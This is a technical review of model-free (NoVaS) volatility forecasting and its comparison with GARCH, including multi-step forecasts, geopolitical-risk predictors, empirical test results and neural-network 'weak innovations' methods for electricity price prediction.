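$$Y_{n+1}^2 = V_n\,\frac{W_{n+1}^2}{1 - a_0 W_{n+1}^2},$$

so the forecaster multiplies $V_n$ by the mean or the median of the fraction. In the example with weight 0.2 on the current square, truncated normal noise gives a median forecast of 0.80 for the squared return.

The mean is infinite in that case, because the fraction grows in inverse proportion to the distance between $W$ and its limit, and truncated normal noise comes close to the limit often enough. Politis shows that the tails of $U_t$ shrink at the same rate as those of a $t$ distribution with two degrees of freedom, although they are much thinner. With $a_0 = 0.1$, values of $U_t$ within ±10 contribute 1.56 to the mean of $U_t^2$, and values within ±100 contribute 1.98. Each further tenfold widening of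 the range adds about 0.4.

Chen and Politis estimate volatility with an average over resampled noise and state that the estimate is consistent if returns have a finite variance given the past. Exactly truncated normal noise would violate that condition. The average is always finite, but a few extreme values can dominate it.

The returns themselves provide another reason to prefer the median. A squared error in forecasting $Y^2$ involves $Y^4$, so the expected squared error is infinite if returns have an infinite fourth moment. Politis examined the daily returns of the S&P 500 from 1928 to 1991. As he added more data, the sample variance stabilized but the sample kurtosis did not, which suggests an infinite fourth moment. Politis makes the same case for the yen–dollar exchange rate and IBM shares in *Model-free versus Model-based Volatility Prediction*.

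One objection is that losses are bounded, because no share can lose more than 100% of its value. Politis answers that the largest daily loss on record, in the 1987 crash, was about 20%, so the bound is too far from observed losses to matter in practice. A sample kurtosis that jumps with each crash means that a few days can determine which forecast has the lowest squared error, though it does not prove that the fourth moment is infinite.

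With normal noise, however, the median is less than half the variance, as in Gneiting's example of the volatile asset. Someone who needs the variance itself, for example to measure a portfolio's risk, still has to estimate a mean.

#### Leaving out the current square

Wu and Karmakar (2021), in *Model-free time-aggregated predictions for econometric datasets*, found that mean forecasts from generalized exponential NoVaS were sometimes extremely large, as in 30-day forecasts for Microsoft shares in 1998 and 1999. They proposed setting $a_0 = 0$ and rescaling the other weights to sum to one. The noise $W_t$ then has no upper limit, and the return is $W_t\sqrt{V_{t-1}}$.

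In the worked example, the weights become 0.375 on the previous squared return and 0.625 on the long-run variance, so $V_{t-1} = 2.125$. A noise value of 1 still gives a return of 1.46, but a noise value of 2 now gives 2.92 instead of 5.83. This version is also faster to fit because the forecaster doesn't need to check the limit on $a_0$ and repeat the search.

The disadvantage of omitting the current squared return is that the kurtosis of the noise may stay above 3, which is why Politis added the term. In that case, resampling the recovered noise is safer than drawing from a normal distribution, whose tails would be too thin.

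### Forecasts several steps ahead

To forecast $h$ days ahead, the forecaster simulates future paths from the predictive equation, updating the squared returns and the long-run variance each day. The forecast is the mean or median of the simulated values of $Y_{n+h}^2$. For prediction intervals, *Optimal Multi-Step-Ahead Prediction of ARCH/GARCH Models and NoVaS Transformation* (2019) adds the forward bootstrap, which refits the weights to each artificial series.

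When forecasting several days ahead, the forecaster should simulate whole paths and take the median only at the end. Wu and Karmakar's step-by-step algorithm does this, although their text describes forecasting one day and inserting that forecast into the equation for the next. Suppose the weights are 0.375 on the previous squared return and 0.625 on a long-run variance that stays at 1, the latest return is 2, and the noise is standard normal. The median forecast for tomorrow's squared return is 0.97. Inserting it gives 0.45 for the day after, but the true median is about 0.50, because tomorrow's squared return could be much larger than its median.

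In an ARCH model, the variance is linear in the squared noise, which averages 1, so setting every future squared noise value to 1 gives the correct mean forecast. *Optimal Multi-Step-Ahead Prediction of ARCH/GARCH Models and NoVaS Transformation* applies this shortcut to NoVaS by setting every $W^2$ to 1, but this is not justified when the formula includes the current square. With $a_0 = 0.1$, the shortcut replaces $U^2$ by $1/0.9 = 1.11$, although values of $U$ within ±10 alone contribute 1.56 to the mean of $U^2$. The simulation algorithm in the same paper does not depend on the shortcut.

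To predict a month's total volatility, the forecaster should add up the squared returns along each path and take the median of the totals, because the median of a sum generally differs from the sum of the daily medians.

### A version based on GARCH

Exponential weights are a convenient choice, but nothing in the ARCH model implies them. *A New Model-free Prediction Method* derives the weights from GARCH(1,1) instead, in its ARCH form with infinitely many lags. Write $a_1$ and $b_1$ for the GARCH coefficients $A$ and $B$. Replacing the constant with terms for the long-run variance and the current square, and stopping after $q$ lags, gives

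$$W_t = \frac{Y_t}{\sqrt{\alpha s_{t-1}^2 + \dfrac{\beta}{1-b_1}\,Y_t^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{q} a_1 b_1^{\,i-1}\,Y_{t-i}^2}}.$$

Some of the printed formulas have $a_i b_i^{\,i-1}$ in place of $a_1 b_1^{\,i-1}$. The printed equation for two-day-ahead forecasts with the existing NoVaS method also uses the variance $s_n^2$ where the definition requires $s_{n+1}^2$.

The forecaster fixes $\alpha$, searches over $\beta$, $a_1$ and $b_1$ to bring the kurtosis close to 3, and rescales the weights on the squared returns to sum to $1-\alpha$. The search covers only combinations that give the current squared return the largest weight. The forecaster chooses $\alpha$ based on forecasting performance, as in the generalized versions.

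The formula has four parameters, but only three are free, because multiplying $\beta$ and $a_1$ by the same number changes nothing after rescaling. The weights on past squares still decline exponentially, while the current square now has its own weight, which need not lie on the same curve. This makes the method more flexible, but it also allows several parameter combinations to give a kurtosis of 3 and lead to different forecasts. The kurtosis rule provides no way to choose the best one.

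Without the current squared return, $\beta$ disappears and $a_1$ cancels, leaving weights proportional to $b_1^{\,i-1}$. Setting $b_1 = e^{-c}$ gives the weights in Wu and Karmakar's version, so the two methods differ only in the range of parameter values that the forecaster searches.

### Adding outside predictors

News about war or the economy may affect volatility before returns reveal the change. GARCHX models allow for this by adding a term $c_1 X_{t-1}$ to the variance equation, where $X$ is an outside variable such as an index of geopolitical risk. Wu and colleagues build a NoVaS transformation from this model. With evident misprints corrected, it is

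$$W_t = \frac{Y_t}{\sqrt{Q_{t-1}}}, \qquad Q_{t-1} = \sum_{i=1}^{p} b_1^{\,i-1}\left(a_1 Y_{t-i}^2 + c_1 X_{t-i}\right) + \alpha s_{t-1,Y}^2 + \beta s_{t-1,X}^2,$$

where $s_{t-1,Y}^2$ and $s_{t-1,X}^2$ are the variances of past returns and past values of the predictor. The printed version has separate sums for the returns and the predictor, with $Y_{t-i}$ instead of $X_{t-i}$ in the second, and omits the squares on the two $s$ terms.

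If $c_1 = 0.1$ and $b_1 = 0.9$, a one-day rise of 1 in the index adds 0.1 to the expression under the root the next day, 0.09 the day after, and 0.081 the day after that. The predictor must not make this expression negative, so Wu and colleagues use absolute values of $X$ in their simulations, where they also drop the $\beta$ term because it barely affects the forecasts. Here $\beta$ weights the predictor's variance, not the current squared return. Because the current return is absent from the denominator, the noise has no upper limit.

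The predictive equation, also corrected, is

$$Y_{T+1} = W_{T+1}\sqrt{Q_T}.$$

The printed equation starts both sums one day too early, which would leave out the latest return and the latest value of the predictor.

Wu and colleagues choose the coefficients by the kurtosis rule and then limit the recovered noise to the range between the 1% and 99% quantiles of a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. This stops a few outliers from distorting the forecasts, but it also means that resampled noise stays within 2.33 standard deviations of its mean, so it is unsuitable for intervals with very high coverage, such as 99%.

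Forecasting more than one day ahead also requires future values of the predictor. Wu and colleagues use the actual values in their tests, but a real forecaster would have to predict them separately. Their 2025 journal version extends the method to several predictors and to interval forecasts.

### Removing leftover correlation

If the recovered $W_t$ are correlated, Wu and colleagues suggest fitting an autoregression to them. Its residuals $\hat\varepsilon_t$ are closer to independent, and its forecast $\hat W_{T+1}$ is the expected next noise value. Adding this forecast to every residual gives the values

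$$\hat W_{T+1} + \hat\varepsilon_t,$$

whose distribution estimates that of the next noise value. For example, suppose the autoregression has a single coefficient of 0.2 and the latest noise value is 1.5. The forecast is 0.3, so a past residual of −0.8 contributes −0.5 as a possible next value. The forecaster puts these values into the predictive equation in place of the original noise.

This step removes linear correlation but not dependence in the squares, so it does not correct a poor estimate of volatility. In versions that include the current square, adding the forecast to a residual can also produce a value beyond $1/\sqrt{a_0}$, for which the inverse does not exist.

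Wu and colleagues describe the step only for one-day forecasts and leave longer horizons as an open question. A natural approach would be to simulate the autoregression forward together with the returns, so that each simulated noise value affects the next.

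## How NoVaS forecasts compare with GARCH forecasts

NoVaS and GARCH(1,1) both forecast volatility from weighted past squared returns, so it isn't clear from theory alone which is more accurate. In most published tests, NoVaS has the smaller error. Its advantage is modest for forecasts one day ahead and sometimes enormous for forecasts a month ahead, but much of that enormous advantage comes from a few very bad GARCH forecasts.

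### How the tests work

The tester fits each method to a moving window of returns, such as days 1 to 250, and forecasts the squared returns that follow. The window then moves forward one day and the tester repeats the exercise until the data run out. For a horizon of $h$ days, Wu and colleagues forecast the average squared return over the whole period,

$$\frac{1}{h}\left(Y_{T+1}^2 + \dots + Y_{T+h}^2\right),$$

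which they call a time-aggregated forecast. The mean squared prediction error (MSPE) is the average squared difference between these forecasts and the outcomes. They divide each method's MSPE by that of GARCH(1,1), so a ratio below 1 means that the method beat GARCH.

Squared returns are a noisy measure of volatility. If returns are normal with a constant variance $\sigma^2$, a forecaster who knows the variance still has a one-day-ahead MSPE of $2\sigma^4$, because the squared return varies that much. A forecaster whose variance is 50% too high has an MSPE of $2.25\sigma^4$, only an eighth more. Averaging squared returns over 20 days reduces the first forecaster's MSPE to $0.1\sigma^4$, and the same 50% error then makes the MSPE 3.5 times as large. One-day ratios therefore tend to be close to 1 even when one method is clearly better. The noise does not favour either method in the long run.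 *A New Model-free Prediction Method* cites a 2005 result by Awartani and Corradi that squared returns can be used to rank GARCH models correctly by squared error.

The Diebold–Mariano test checks whether two methods differ in forecast accuracy by more than chance would explain. Let $d_t$ be the difference between their squared errors for forecast $t$. The test divides the average of the $d_t$ by its standard error and compares the result with a standard normal distribution. The standard error must account for overlap between the forecast periods, since neighbouring 20-day periods share 19 days.

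### One-day forecasts and changing markets

Gulay and Emec (2018), who were outside the group that developed NoVaS, compared it with three GARCH models in *Comparison of forecasting performances*, using the S&P 500 and the Turkish BIST 100 index. The three were GARCH(1,1) and two asymmetric versions, EGARCH and GJR-GARCH, which let volatility rise more after a fall than after an equal gain. They used the generalized error distribution, which allows heavier tails than the normal. NoVaS forecast better out of sample than all three models, whether they calculated returns from logarithms or as simple percentages.

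Chen and Politis (2019) compared the two approaches on simulated series, forecasting several days ahead. *A New Model-free Prediction Method* reports that NoVaS beat standard GARCH most of the time at five days. A year later, Chen and Politis studied markets whose behaviour changes, refitting both methods to short moving windows to give time-varying NoVaS and time-varying GARCH. They used the predictive median for both methods and measured absolute instead of squared error, because returns may have no finite fourth moment.

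In Chen and Politis's first simulation, the GARCH coefficients jump halfway through a series of 1,001 returns, from $A = 0.10$ and $B = 0.73$ to $A = 0.05$ and $B = 0.93$, which raises the long-run variance 8.5-fold. In the second, the coefficients drift between the same values. They used normal noise to give GARCH an advantage, generated 500 series of each kind, and compared the forecast errors at 16 points in time.

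Before the jump, when GARCH was the true model, NoVaS still forecast better with windows of 125 days, but GARCH did as well or better with 250 days. After the jump, the GARCH forecasts became erratic, while NoVaS adapted almost immediately. With drifting coefficients, the NoVaS error was a small fraction of the GARCH error. Chen and Politis attribute GARCH's poor results to the instability of maximum likelihood estimation in short windows. The results are therefore stronger evidence against fitting GARCH this way to 125 or 250 days of data than against the GARCH equation itself.

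#### A better measure of volatility

Chen and Politis also tested the methods against realized volatility, which adds up the squared returns within each day. They used 30-minute returns on IBM shares. A sum of several squared returns is much less noisy than one squared daily return. The table shows the mean absolute deviation of the errors, in units of 0.0001, with windows of 126 days:

| Method | July 2010 – July 2012 | January 2013 – November 2016 |
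|---|---|---|
| GARCH, normal noise | 1.42 | 1.36 |
| GARCH, $t$ noise | 1.40 | 1.34 |
| Simple NoVaS | 1.45 | 1.66 |
| Exponential NoVaS | 1.36 | 1.55 |
| Generalized exponential NoVaS | 1.12 | 1.11 |

The basic NoVaS versions did worse than GARCH in three of the four comparisons with $t$ noise. The generalized version, which puts some weight on the long-run variance, had errors 17% to 20% smaller than GARCH with $t$ noise. This is some of the best evidence for NoVaS, since neither the noise in squared returns nor a few extreme forecasts can easily explain it. However, Chen and Politis subtract each method's average error before measuring the deviation, so a method that is always too high by the same amount is not penalized.

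#### Interval forecasts

For squared returns one day ahead, with windows of 125 days, Chen and Politis report these coverages for nominal 95% intervals:

| Simulated series | Generalized exponential NoVaS | GARCH |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary, $A = 0.10$, $B = 0.73$ | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| Stationary, $A = 0.05$, $B = 0.93$ | 94.7% | 91.4% |
| Drifting coefficients | 95.0% | 88.5% |
| Jump in coefficients | 95.0% | 90.1% |

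The second row is hard to believe. That series has a long-run variance of 0.0005, so even a forecaster who knew the variance would need an interval about 0.0019 long, but the reported average length for NoVaS is 0.00027. A misplaced power of ten could explain this, and so could the way coverage was counted. The paper's description suggests that each interval was checked against next values simulated by the same method. If so, the figures partly measure how well each method's intervals match its own simulations, and the NoVaS advantage in coverage needs a new test.

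### Forecasts for a month

Investors often care more about volatility over the coming month than on any single day, so Wu and Karmakar tested forecasts aggregated over 30 days. They returned to squared error as the measure of accuracy. The older exponential version of NoVaS was unreliable at this horizon. Its MSPE was 1.38 times that of GARCH on a simulated stationary GARCH series and twice that of GARCH for Tesla shares in 2019. Removing the current return from the denominator reduced these ratios to 0.99 and 0.87.

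*A New Model-free Prediction Method* added the GARCH-based transformation and many more data sets. Its journal version is *A model-free approach to do long-term volatility forecasting and its variants* (2023). The results vary so much that medians describe them best. The first three rows below cover Apple, Bank of America, McDonald's, Microsoft, Tesla and Bitcoin in 2018 and again in 2019, making 12 data sets. The last row covers eight shares and Bitcoin from November 2019 to October 2020.

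| NoVaS version | Median ratio, 1 day | 5 days | 30 days | Losses to GARCH at 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 6 of 12 |
| GARCH-based | 0.96 | 1.02 | 0.96 | 4 of 12 |
| GARCH-based, no current return | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 2 of 12 |
| GARCH-based, no current return, pandemic year | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.008 | 0 of 9 |

Only the NoVaS version without the current return clearly outperformed GARCH in ordinary years, but every version did so in the pandemic year, often by a factor of a hundred or more.

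Even the ordinary-year ratios make NoVaS look better than it is. For each data set, the testers ran it with eight weights on the long-run variance and in four variants, using the mean or the median and normal or resampled noise. They reported the best of the 32 results and compared it with a single GARCH result. If 32 independent methods were all exactly as good as GARCH, and their ratios in a short test varied around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the lowest ratio would average about 0.90. The NoVaS variants are closely related, so the real effect is smaller, but it could account for much of the apparent improvement in a ratio like 0.94. Reporting the best result was reasonable for comparing NoVaS versions at their best, which was the purpose of the exercise, but a forecaster has to choose a version in advance.

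The samples are also smaller than the number of forecasts suggests. One year of data with a 100-day window gives 120 forecasts of 30 days each, but these cover only about 150 days, or five separate 30-day periods. Wu and Karmakar report Clark–West significance tests, but these compare NoVaS versions with each other, not with GARCH.

The S&P 500 entry for the pandemic year looks like a mistake. Its ratios are almost identical to those for 2019, although the Dow Jones ratios fell sharply between the two periods. A later table in the same paper gives 0.59 instead of 0.96 for the same one-day forecast.

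### A few forecasts that decide the result

For Bitcoin in the pandemic year, the 30-day ratio was $7.75 \times 10^{-17}$. Its square root implies that the typical GARCH error was more than 100 million times the NoVaS error. No one would have used a GARCH forecast that inaccurate, so the ratio is little help in comparing the methods on a normal day.

GARCH can produce forecasts this large because it multiplies the variance's excess over its long-run level by $A+B$ each day. In a short window that includes a crash, the estimates of $A$ and $B$ can add up to more than 1, and the forecasts then grow with the horizon. If they added up to 2, the forecast variance would be about 500 million times larger on day 30 than on day 1. Wu and Karmakar describe the problem as accumulated error.

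With squared error, one very large forecast error can decide the comparison. Suppose NoVaS is off by 1 in all 220 forecasts, while GARCH is off by 1 in 219 of them and by 100 in the other. The ratio of NoVaS's MSPE to GARCH's is 0.02, although the methods were equally accurate in 99.5% of the forecasts. With absolute error, the ratio would be 0.69.

NoVaS has the advantage of rarely producing such forecasts, at least when the current return is left out of the denominator. Its weights sum to 1, and part of the weight is on the long-run variance, which keeps the forecasts from growing without bound. But an analyst can give GARCH similar protection by requiring $A+B$ to stay below 1, or by discarding any forecast far above anything in the record. Comparing NoVaS with GARCH protected in this way would show how much of the 30-day advantage remains.

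### Adding geopolitical risk

Wu and colleagues tested the version with outside predictors first on simulated series of 4,694 returns, using 250-day windows. In all three of their models, the variance depends on an outside variable as well as on past returns. Models 1 and 2 have constant coefficients and noise from a $t$ distribution with four degrees of freedom. In model 3 the coefficients drift and the noise has five degrees of freedom. These are the MSPE ratios to plain GARCH, which ignores the outside variable:

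| Model and method | 1 step | 5 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1: GARCHX | 0.985 | 1.007 | 0.854 |
| Model 1: NoVaS | 0.842 | 0.566 | 0.222 |
| Model 2: GARCHX | 1.014 | 0.957 | 0.701 |
| Model 2: NoVaS | 0.798 | 0.818 | 0.085 |
| Model 3: GARCHX | 0.921 | 0.956 | 2.680 |
| Model 3: NoVaS | 0.870 | 1.276 | 0.006 |

NoVaS had the lower error in every comparison except the five-step one in model 3, where its error was 28% larger than that of GARCH. Its largest advantage was also in model 3, at 20 steps, where the MSPE of GARCHX was more than 400 times as large. But the Diebold–Mariano test of NoVaS against GARCHX gives a p-value of 0.102 there, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. One would expect this if a few forecasts were responsible for the difference, and Wu and colleagues trace the poor GARCHX results to some extremely large predictions.

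The simulations also measure error by MSPE, which does not suit their noise. A $t$ distribution with four degrees of freedom has no finite fourth moment, so the true MSPE in models 1 and 2 is infinite for every method. The average in any one simulation is finite, but the largest few returns dominate it, and a new simulation could give quite different ratios. The Diebold–Mariano test is even less reliable, because its standard error requires still higher moments to be finite.

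Model 2 may also lack a finite long-run variance. A $t$ variable with four degrees of freedom has variance 2, and Wu and colleagues do not mention rescaling it to 1. Without rescaling, the expected variance grows by about 9% a day, because $0.8895 + 0.1 \times 2 = 1.09$.

#### Three stock markets

The real data are daily returns of the German, Austrian and Swiss stock indices from January 2006 to August 2023. The main predictor is a newspaper-based index of geopolitical risk by Caldara and Iacoviello. The table gives the MSPE ratios to plain GARCH:

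| Country and horizon | GARCHX with geopolitical risk | NoVaS without predictors | NoVaS with geopolitical risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1 day | 1.010 | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| Germany, 5 days | 1.024 | 0.922 | 0.953 |
| Germany, 20 days | 0.998 | 0.518 | 0.557 |
| Austria, 1 day | 0.999 | 1.062 | 1.076 |
| Austria, 5 days | 0.990 | 1.041 | 1.121 |
| Austria, 20 days | 0.964 | 0.715 | 0.831 |
| Switzerland, 1 day | 1.003 | 1.010 | 1.005 |
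| Switzerland, 5 days | 0.994 | 0.786 | 0.799 |
| Switzerland, 20 days | 0.797 | 0.128 | 0.133 |

At a one-day horizon, NoVaS was no better than GARCH. At 20 days, it was better in all three countries. With the risk index included, it also beat GARCHX at 20 days, significantly in Germany ($p = 0.012$) and Switzerland ($p = 0.008$) but not quite significantly in Austria ($p = 0.068$).

Adding the index to NoVaS increased the error in eight of the nine comparisons, even though the test supplied the index's actual future values. The gains at 20 days therefore come from the transformation.

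The result for Austria reversed when the predictor was instead an index of economic activity based on Google searches. GARCHX had ratios of 0.982, 0.912 and 0.654, while NoVaS had 1.077, 1.169 and 0.866. One-sided tests of whether NoVaS was better gave p-values of 0.995 or higher, which is strong evidence that GARCHX was better.

Wu and colleagues also ran a shorter test on data from January 2021 to February 2023, using an index of uncertainty about the war in Ukraine that other researchers had built from German Twitter posts. NoVaS did worse than GARCH in five of the six comparisons of one-day and five-day forecasts. At 20 days its ratios were 0.90 in Germany, 0.82 in Austria and 0.88 in Switzerland, and only the Austrian advantage over GARCHX was significant. The data after the first 250-day window contain only about 15 separate 20-day stretches.

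### Stronger competitors

Most of these tests use windows of 250 days or fewer. Wu and colleagues have a good reason for this, since the market may not be stationary over a longer period. But short windows favour methods with few free parameters. Exponential NoVaS has one or two, while GARCH(1,1) has three and GARCHX at least four. In Chen and Politis's simulation, doubling the window from 125 to 250 days was enough for GARCH to match NoVaS while the market was stable. A bank with ten years of prices could compare each method at its best by using a longer window for GARCH than for NoVaS.

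Plain GARCH(1,1) is a respectable benchmark for forecasts one day ahead. *Forecasting stock index volatility with GARCH models* compared seven GARCH-type models on 21 stock indices from 2000 to 2013, and the standard model beat the more advanced ones. However, Gulay and Emec (2019) found that how well a GARCH model seems to forecast depends on the error measure. They also found that GARCH forecasts were better one step ahead than several steps ahead, so GARCH may be a weak benchmark for forecasts a month ahead even when it is adequate for the next day.

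A fairer monthly test would include GARCH fits designed to resist outliers, such as the method Peng and Yao proposed in 2003, which minimizes absolute instead of squared deviations. Chen and Politis cite this method but fit their own GARCH models by maximum likelihood. They also tried $t$ noise instead of normal noise, which makes the fit somewhat more robust, and this reduced the GARCH errors for IBM by less than 4%. The comparisons also omit the simplest forecast, the average squared return over the window. This forecast cannot grow without bound, and it is often hard to beat at long horizons because today's volatility is less useful for predicting volatility further ahead.

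The more serious omission is models that forecast from realized volatility, which is computed from the price movements within each day that a daily squared return mostly discards. The best known of these models is the heterogeneous autoregressive (HAR) model, which predicts tomorrow's realized volatility from its averages over the past day, week and month. Shi, Yu and Zhang (2025) compare several versions of it with long-memory models and with "rough volatility" models, whose volatility follows a very irregular path, on a large panel of shares and cryptocurrencies. Chen and Politis could have fitted a HAR model to their 30-minute returns for IBM, but they used those returns only to score methods that forecast from daily data.

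## Transformations learned by neural networks

A neural network can learn a nonlinear transformation of many past values without a formula chosen in advance. NoVaS, by contrast, uses a formula based on ARCH, and kernel estimates become impractical with more than a few lags. In 2023, Wang and colleagues at Cornell University trained one network to turn a stationary series into i.i.d. uniform noise and another to reverse the transformation, and used them to forecast electricity prices.

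### Weak innovations

One network, the encoder $G$, computes a noise value from present and past data. The other, the decoder $H$, computes an output from present and past noise:

$$V_t = G(Y_t, Y_{t-1}, \dots), \qquad \hat Y_t = H(V_t, V_{t-1}, \dots).$$

In the innovations representation, the output equals the data. Wang and colleagues still require i.i.d. uniform noise, but they let the output be a different series with the same joint distributions as the data. They call the resulting noise weak innovations.

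The relaxation is meant to admit series that are not determined by their own noise, such as Rosenblatt's two-state chain. Another test case is $Y_t = u_t + 2.5\,u_{t-1}$, with $u_t$ i.i.d. uniform on −1 to 1. Solving for the noise gives $u_t = Y_t - 2.5\,u_{t-1}$, so an error in an old noise value grows 2.5-fold at every step, and this formula cannot recover $u_t$ from the past. But a decoder can easily produce a series with the right distribution by applying the original equation to other noise.

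Rosenblatt's existence theorem for Markov chains does not quite cover this definition, because he also dropped the requirement that the noise come from the data. Two-valued data cannot produce uniform noise, so the two-state chain has no weak innovations unless the encoder also receives random draws. Wang, Tong and Zhao (2024) call the general existence question open in *Generative Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting and Applications in Grid Operations*.

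### Training with two discriminators

Wang and colleagues train the networks using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are. A third network, called a discriminator, estimates this distance by giving every input a score. The scores of two inputs may not differ by more than the inputs themselves do. The distance is the largest difference between the two distributions' average scores that any such scoring can produce. For example, suppose the encoder's values are uniform on 0 to 0.8 instead of 0 to 1. If each value's score is the value itself, the averages are 0.4 and 0.5. No permitted scoring gives a larger difference, so the distance is 0.1.

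The full objective has two discriminators:

$$\min_{G,H}\,\max_{D_1,D_2}\;\big(E[D_1(U)] - E[D_1(V)]\big) + \lambda\big(E[D_2(Y)] - E[D_2(\hat Y)]\big).$$

The discriminator $D_1$ compares the encoder's noise $V$ with computer-generated i.i.d. uniform noise $U$, and the discriminator $D_2$ compares the decoder's output with the data. The relative weight of the two comparisons is $\lambda$. Training adjusts the discriminators to widen the differences they measure, and the encoder and decoder to narrow them.

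All four symbols stand for blocks of consecutive values. If $D_1$ received one value at a time, it could test only whether the noise was uniform, not whether it was independent. In the 2023 tests, the blocks contained 50 values and the encoder and decoder each used the latest 20 inputs, so the objective could not detect dependence across more than 50 steps.

An earlier autoencoder by Wang and Tong, the exact version, had to reproduce the data themselves and used squared error in place of $D_2$. Wang and colleagues compared the noise from the exact and weak versions with a runs test, which counts stretches of consecutive rises and falls. On six data sets, the weak version's p-values ranged from 0.77 to 0.95, while the exact version failed on four with p-values below 0.001. The relaxation therefore seems to make i.i.d.-looking noise easier to learn. But the runs test depends only on the order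 of the values, and the weak version passed it even on a two-state chain, where the noise cannot have been uniform.

### Forecasts from future noise

To forecast $T$ steps ahead, the forecaster runs the observed data through the encoder to get the past noise, draws $T$ fresh uniform values for the future noise, and runs both through the decoder. Wang and colleagues repeat the draw 1,000 times to estimate the predictive distribution.

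This is the limit model-free bootstrap without the re-estimation step, so its prediction intervals leave out estimation error. Retraining four networks on each of 1,000 artificial series would take a great deal of computation.

Politis's predictive equation uses the observed values as well as the noise. The decoder receives only the noise, so the forecast cannot use any information that the encoder discards.

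### Does the noise carry enough information?

Wang and colleagues claim in a 2023 theorem that the predictive distribution of the data given past data equals that of the decoder's output given past noise, so nothing is lost by predicting from the noise instead. In the proof, they first show that the output's next value has the same predictive distribution as the data's after the same history, because the output and the data have the same joint distributions. They then assume that the decoder is injective, meaning that different noise histories never give the same output, so knowing the past output amounts to knowing the past noise.

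The history in this proof is the decoder's own past output, but the forecaster needs a prediction that continues the observed data. For example, in a Gaussian AR(1) with $\varphi = 0.9$, the encoder can compute $V_t = \Phi(\varepsilon_t)$ and the decoder can rebuild the series from this noise with every sign reversed. The noise is exactly i.i.d. uniform and the reversed series has the same distribution as the original, so the two maps pass both discriminators. Both maps are also injective. But if the latest value is 2, the decoder's forecast is centred on −1.8 instead of 1.8.

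The noise in that example contains all the information in the series, but the decoder decodes it incorrectly. Noise can also lose information. Suppose each value has a random size $m_t$, uniform on 0 to 1, and a sign that repeats the previous sign with probability 0.8. Let the encoder output $0.8\,m_t$ when the sign repeats and $0.8 + 0.2\,m_t$ when it switches. These outputs are i.i.d. uniform, but flipping every sign in the series leaves them unchanged, so they contain no information about the current sign. A decoder can still turn this noise into a series with exactly the right distribution. However, its forecasts will give the next value a 0.8 probability of having the current sign half the time and a 0.2 probability the other half, when the correct probability is always 0.8.

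Both failures are possible because the 2023 objective does not tie the decoder to the observed history. Once the noise is i.i.d. uniform, the distribution of the output depends only on the decoder. A decoder trained on computer-generated noise unrelated to the data would reach the same perfect score. The objective also allows a decoder that forecasts well, but does not favour it.

#### A stricter definition

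Wang, Zhao and Tong (2024), in *Probabilistic Forecasting of Real-Time Electricity Market Signals via Interpretable Generative AI*, largely repair this. They require the observed past, followed by the decoder's output for the future, to have the same joint distribution as the real series:

$$(Y_0,\dots,Y_t,\hat Y_{t+1},\dots,\hat Y_{t+T}) \;\overset{d}{=}\; (Y_0,\dots,Y_{t+T}).$$

The second discriminator now compares these longer stretches. It would reject the sign-reversing decoder, which follows a 2 with values around −1.8. The new theorem also no longer requires the decoder to be injective.

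Its proof still has a gap. The forecast replaces the future noise with fresh uniform draws, which is valid given the observed past only if the future noise is independent of that past. I.i.d. noise does not guarantee this. For example, the noise remains i.i.d. if an encoder outputs each value one day late, but tomorrow's value is then already known from today's data. Tong and Wang (2025), in *AI Foundation Model for Time Series with Innovations Representation*, acknowledge that weak innovations are independent of the decoder's past output rather than of the past data.

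If we add this independence as a condition, the forecast has exactly the correct predictive distribution. Without it, the stricter definition implies only that the forecast is the average of the correct predictive distributions over all histories that produce the same noise. This forecast has the right coverage on average but may be less precise than the data allow.

Noise that does not determine the past can be enough for forecasting, because only some features of the past affect the future. In an ARCH series, for example, the signs of past returns are irrelevant. But matching the distribution of the output does not ensure that the noise keeps the relevant features. In their proof, Tong and Wang return to the looser definition and assume an injective encoder instead. The sign-reversed autoregression also satisfies that assumption, but its forecasts are still wrong.

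### What the convergence theorem assumes

The definitions use the infinite past, while real networks have a limited number of inputs, $m$. Wang and colleagues prove that the distributions of the noise and the output converge to the right ones as $m$ grows. The 2024 version extends this to the observed past joined to the generated future. Both versions make three assumptions:

- The series has weak innovations, with a continuous decoder (in 2024, a continuous encoder as well).
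- Networks with $m$ inputs can approximate the ideal encoder and decoder, with an error that vanishes as $m$ grows.
- The training data are unlimited, and training always finds the global optimum.

The existence assumption is hard to check for a real series. The approximation assumption in the 2023 version requires a finite network to be uniformly close to the ideal decoder, which is impossible for an AR(1) with $\varphi = 0.9$ and normal noise. For example, a decoder with 20 inputs leaves out 12% of the value from 20 steps earlier, and that value can be arbitrarily large. The 2024 version uses mean squared distance instead, which makes the assumption easier to satisfy.

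The theorem assumes that training reaches the optimum, so it does not address the statistical problem of learning from limited data. A month of five-minute prices contains fewer than 9,000 values, and networks trained against each other may never reach the optimum. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence and, unlike Dai and colleagues' theorem for Markov series, no bound on the coverage error at a given sample size.

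### Electricity prices in February 2023

Wholesale electricity prices in the United States come from an optimization that balances supply and demand across the grid. When a power line reaches its capacity, a tiny change in flow can make the price jump. Wang and colleagues used five-minute prices from New England and New York for February 2023 to compare their method with others, including DeepAR, a recurrent network that predicts the parameters of a distribution; TLAE, an autoencoder with normally distributed noise; and NPTS, which draws past values at random.

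The table shows mean squared errors divided by the mean squared price, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) that Wang, Tong and Zhao added in 2024. The CRPS measures the squared distance between the predicted distribution function and a step function at the actual outcome, so lower scores are better. For a forecast of a single number, it equals the absolute error.

| Market and horizon | Squared error: weak innovations | Best competitor | CRPS: weak innovations | Best competitor |
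|---|---|---|---|---|
| New England, 75 minutes | 0.086 | 0.106 (DeepAR) | 0.402 | 0.415 (NPTS) |
| New England, 2 hours | 0.087 | 0.125 (NPTS) | 0.422 | 0.419 (NPTS) |
| New York, 75 minutes | 0.088 | 0.095 (DeepAR) | 0.074 | 0.090 (DeepAR) |
| New York, 2 hours | 0.089 | 0.149 (TLAE) | 0.104 | 0.107 (DeepAR) |

The method had the lowest squared error every time, but its advantage in predicting the whole distribution was small. In New England it did about as well as random draws from past prices. Its median forecast for New England 75 minutes ahead was 4% less accurate than repeating the latest price, but it was 5% to 20% more accurate in the other three cases.

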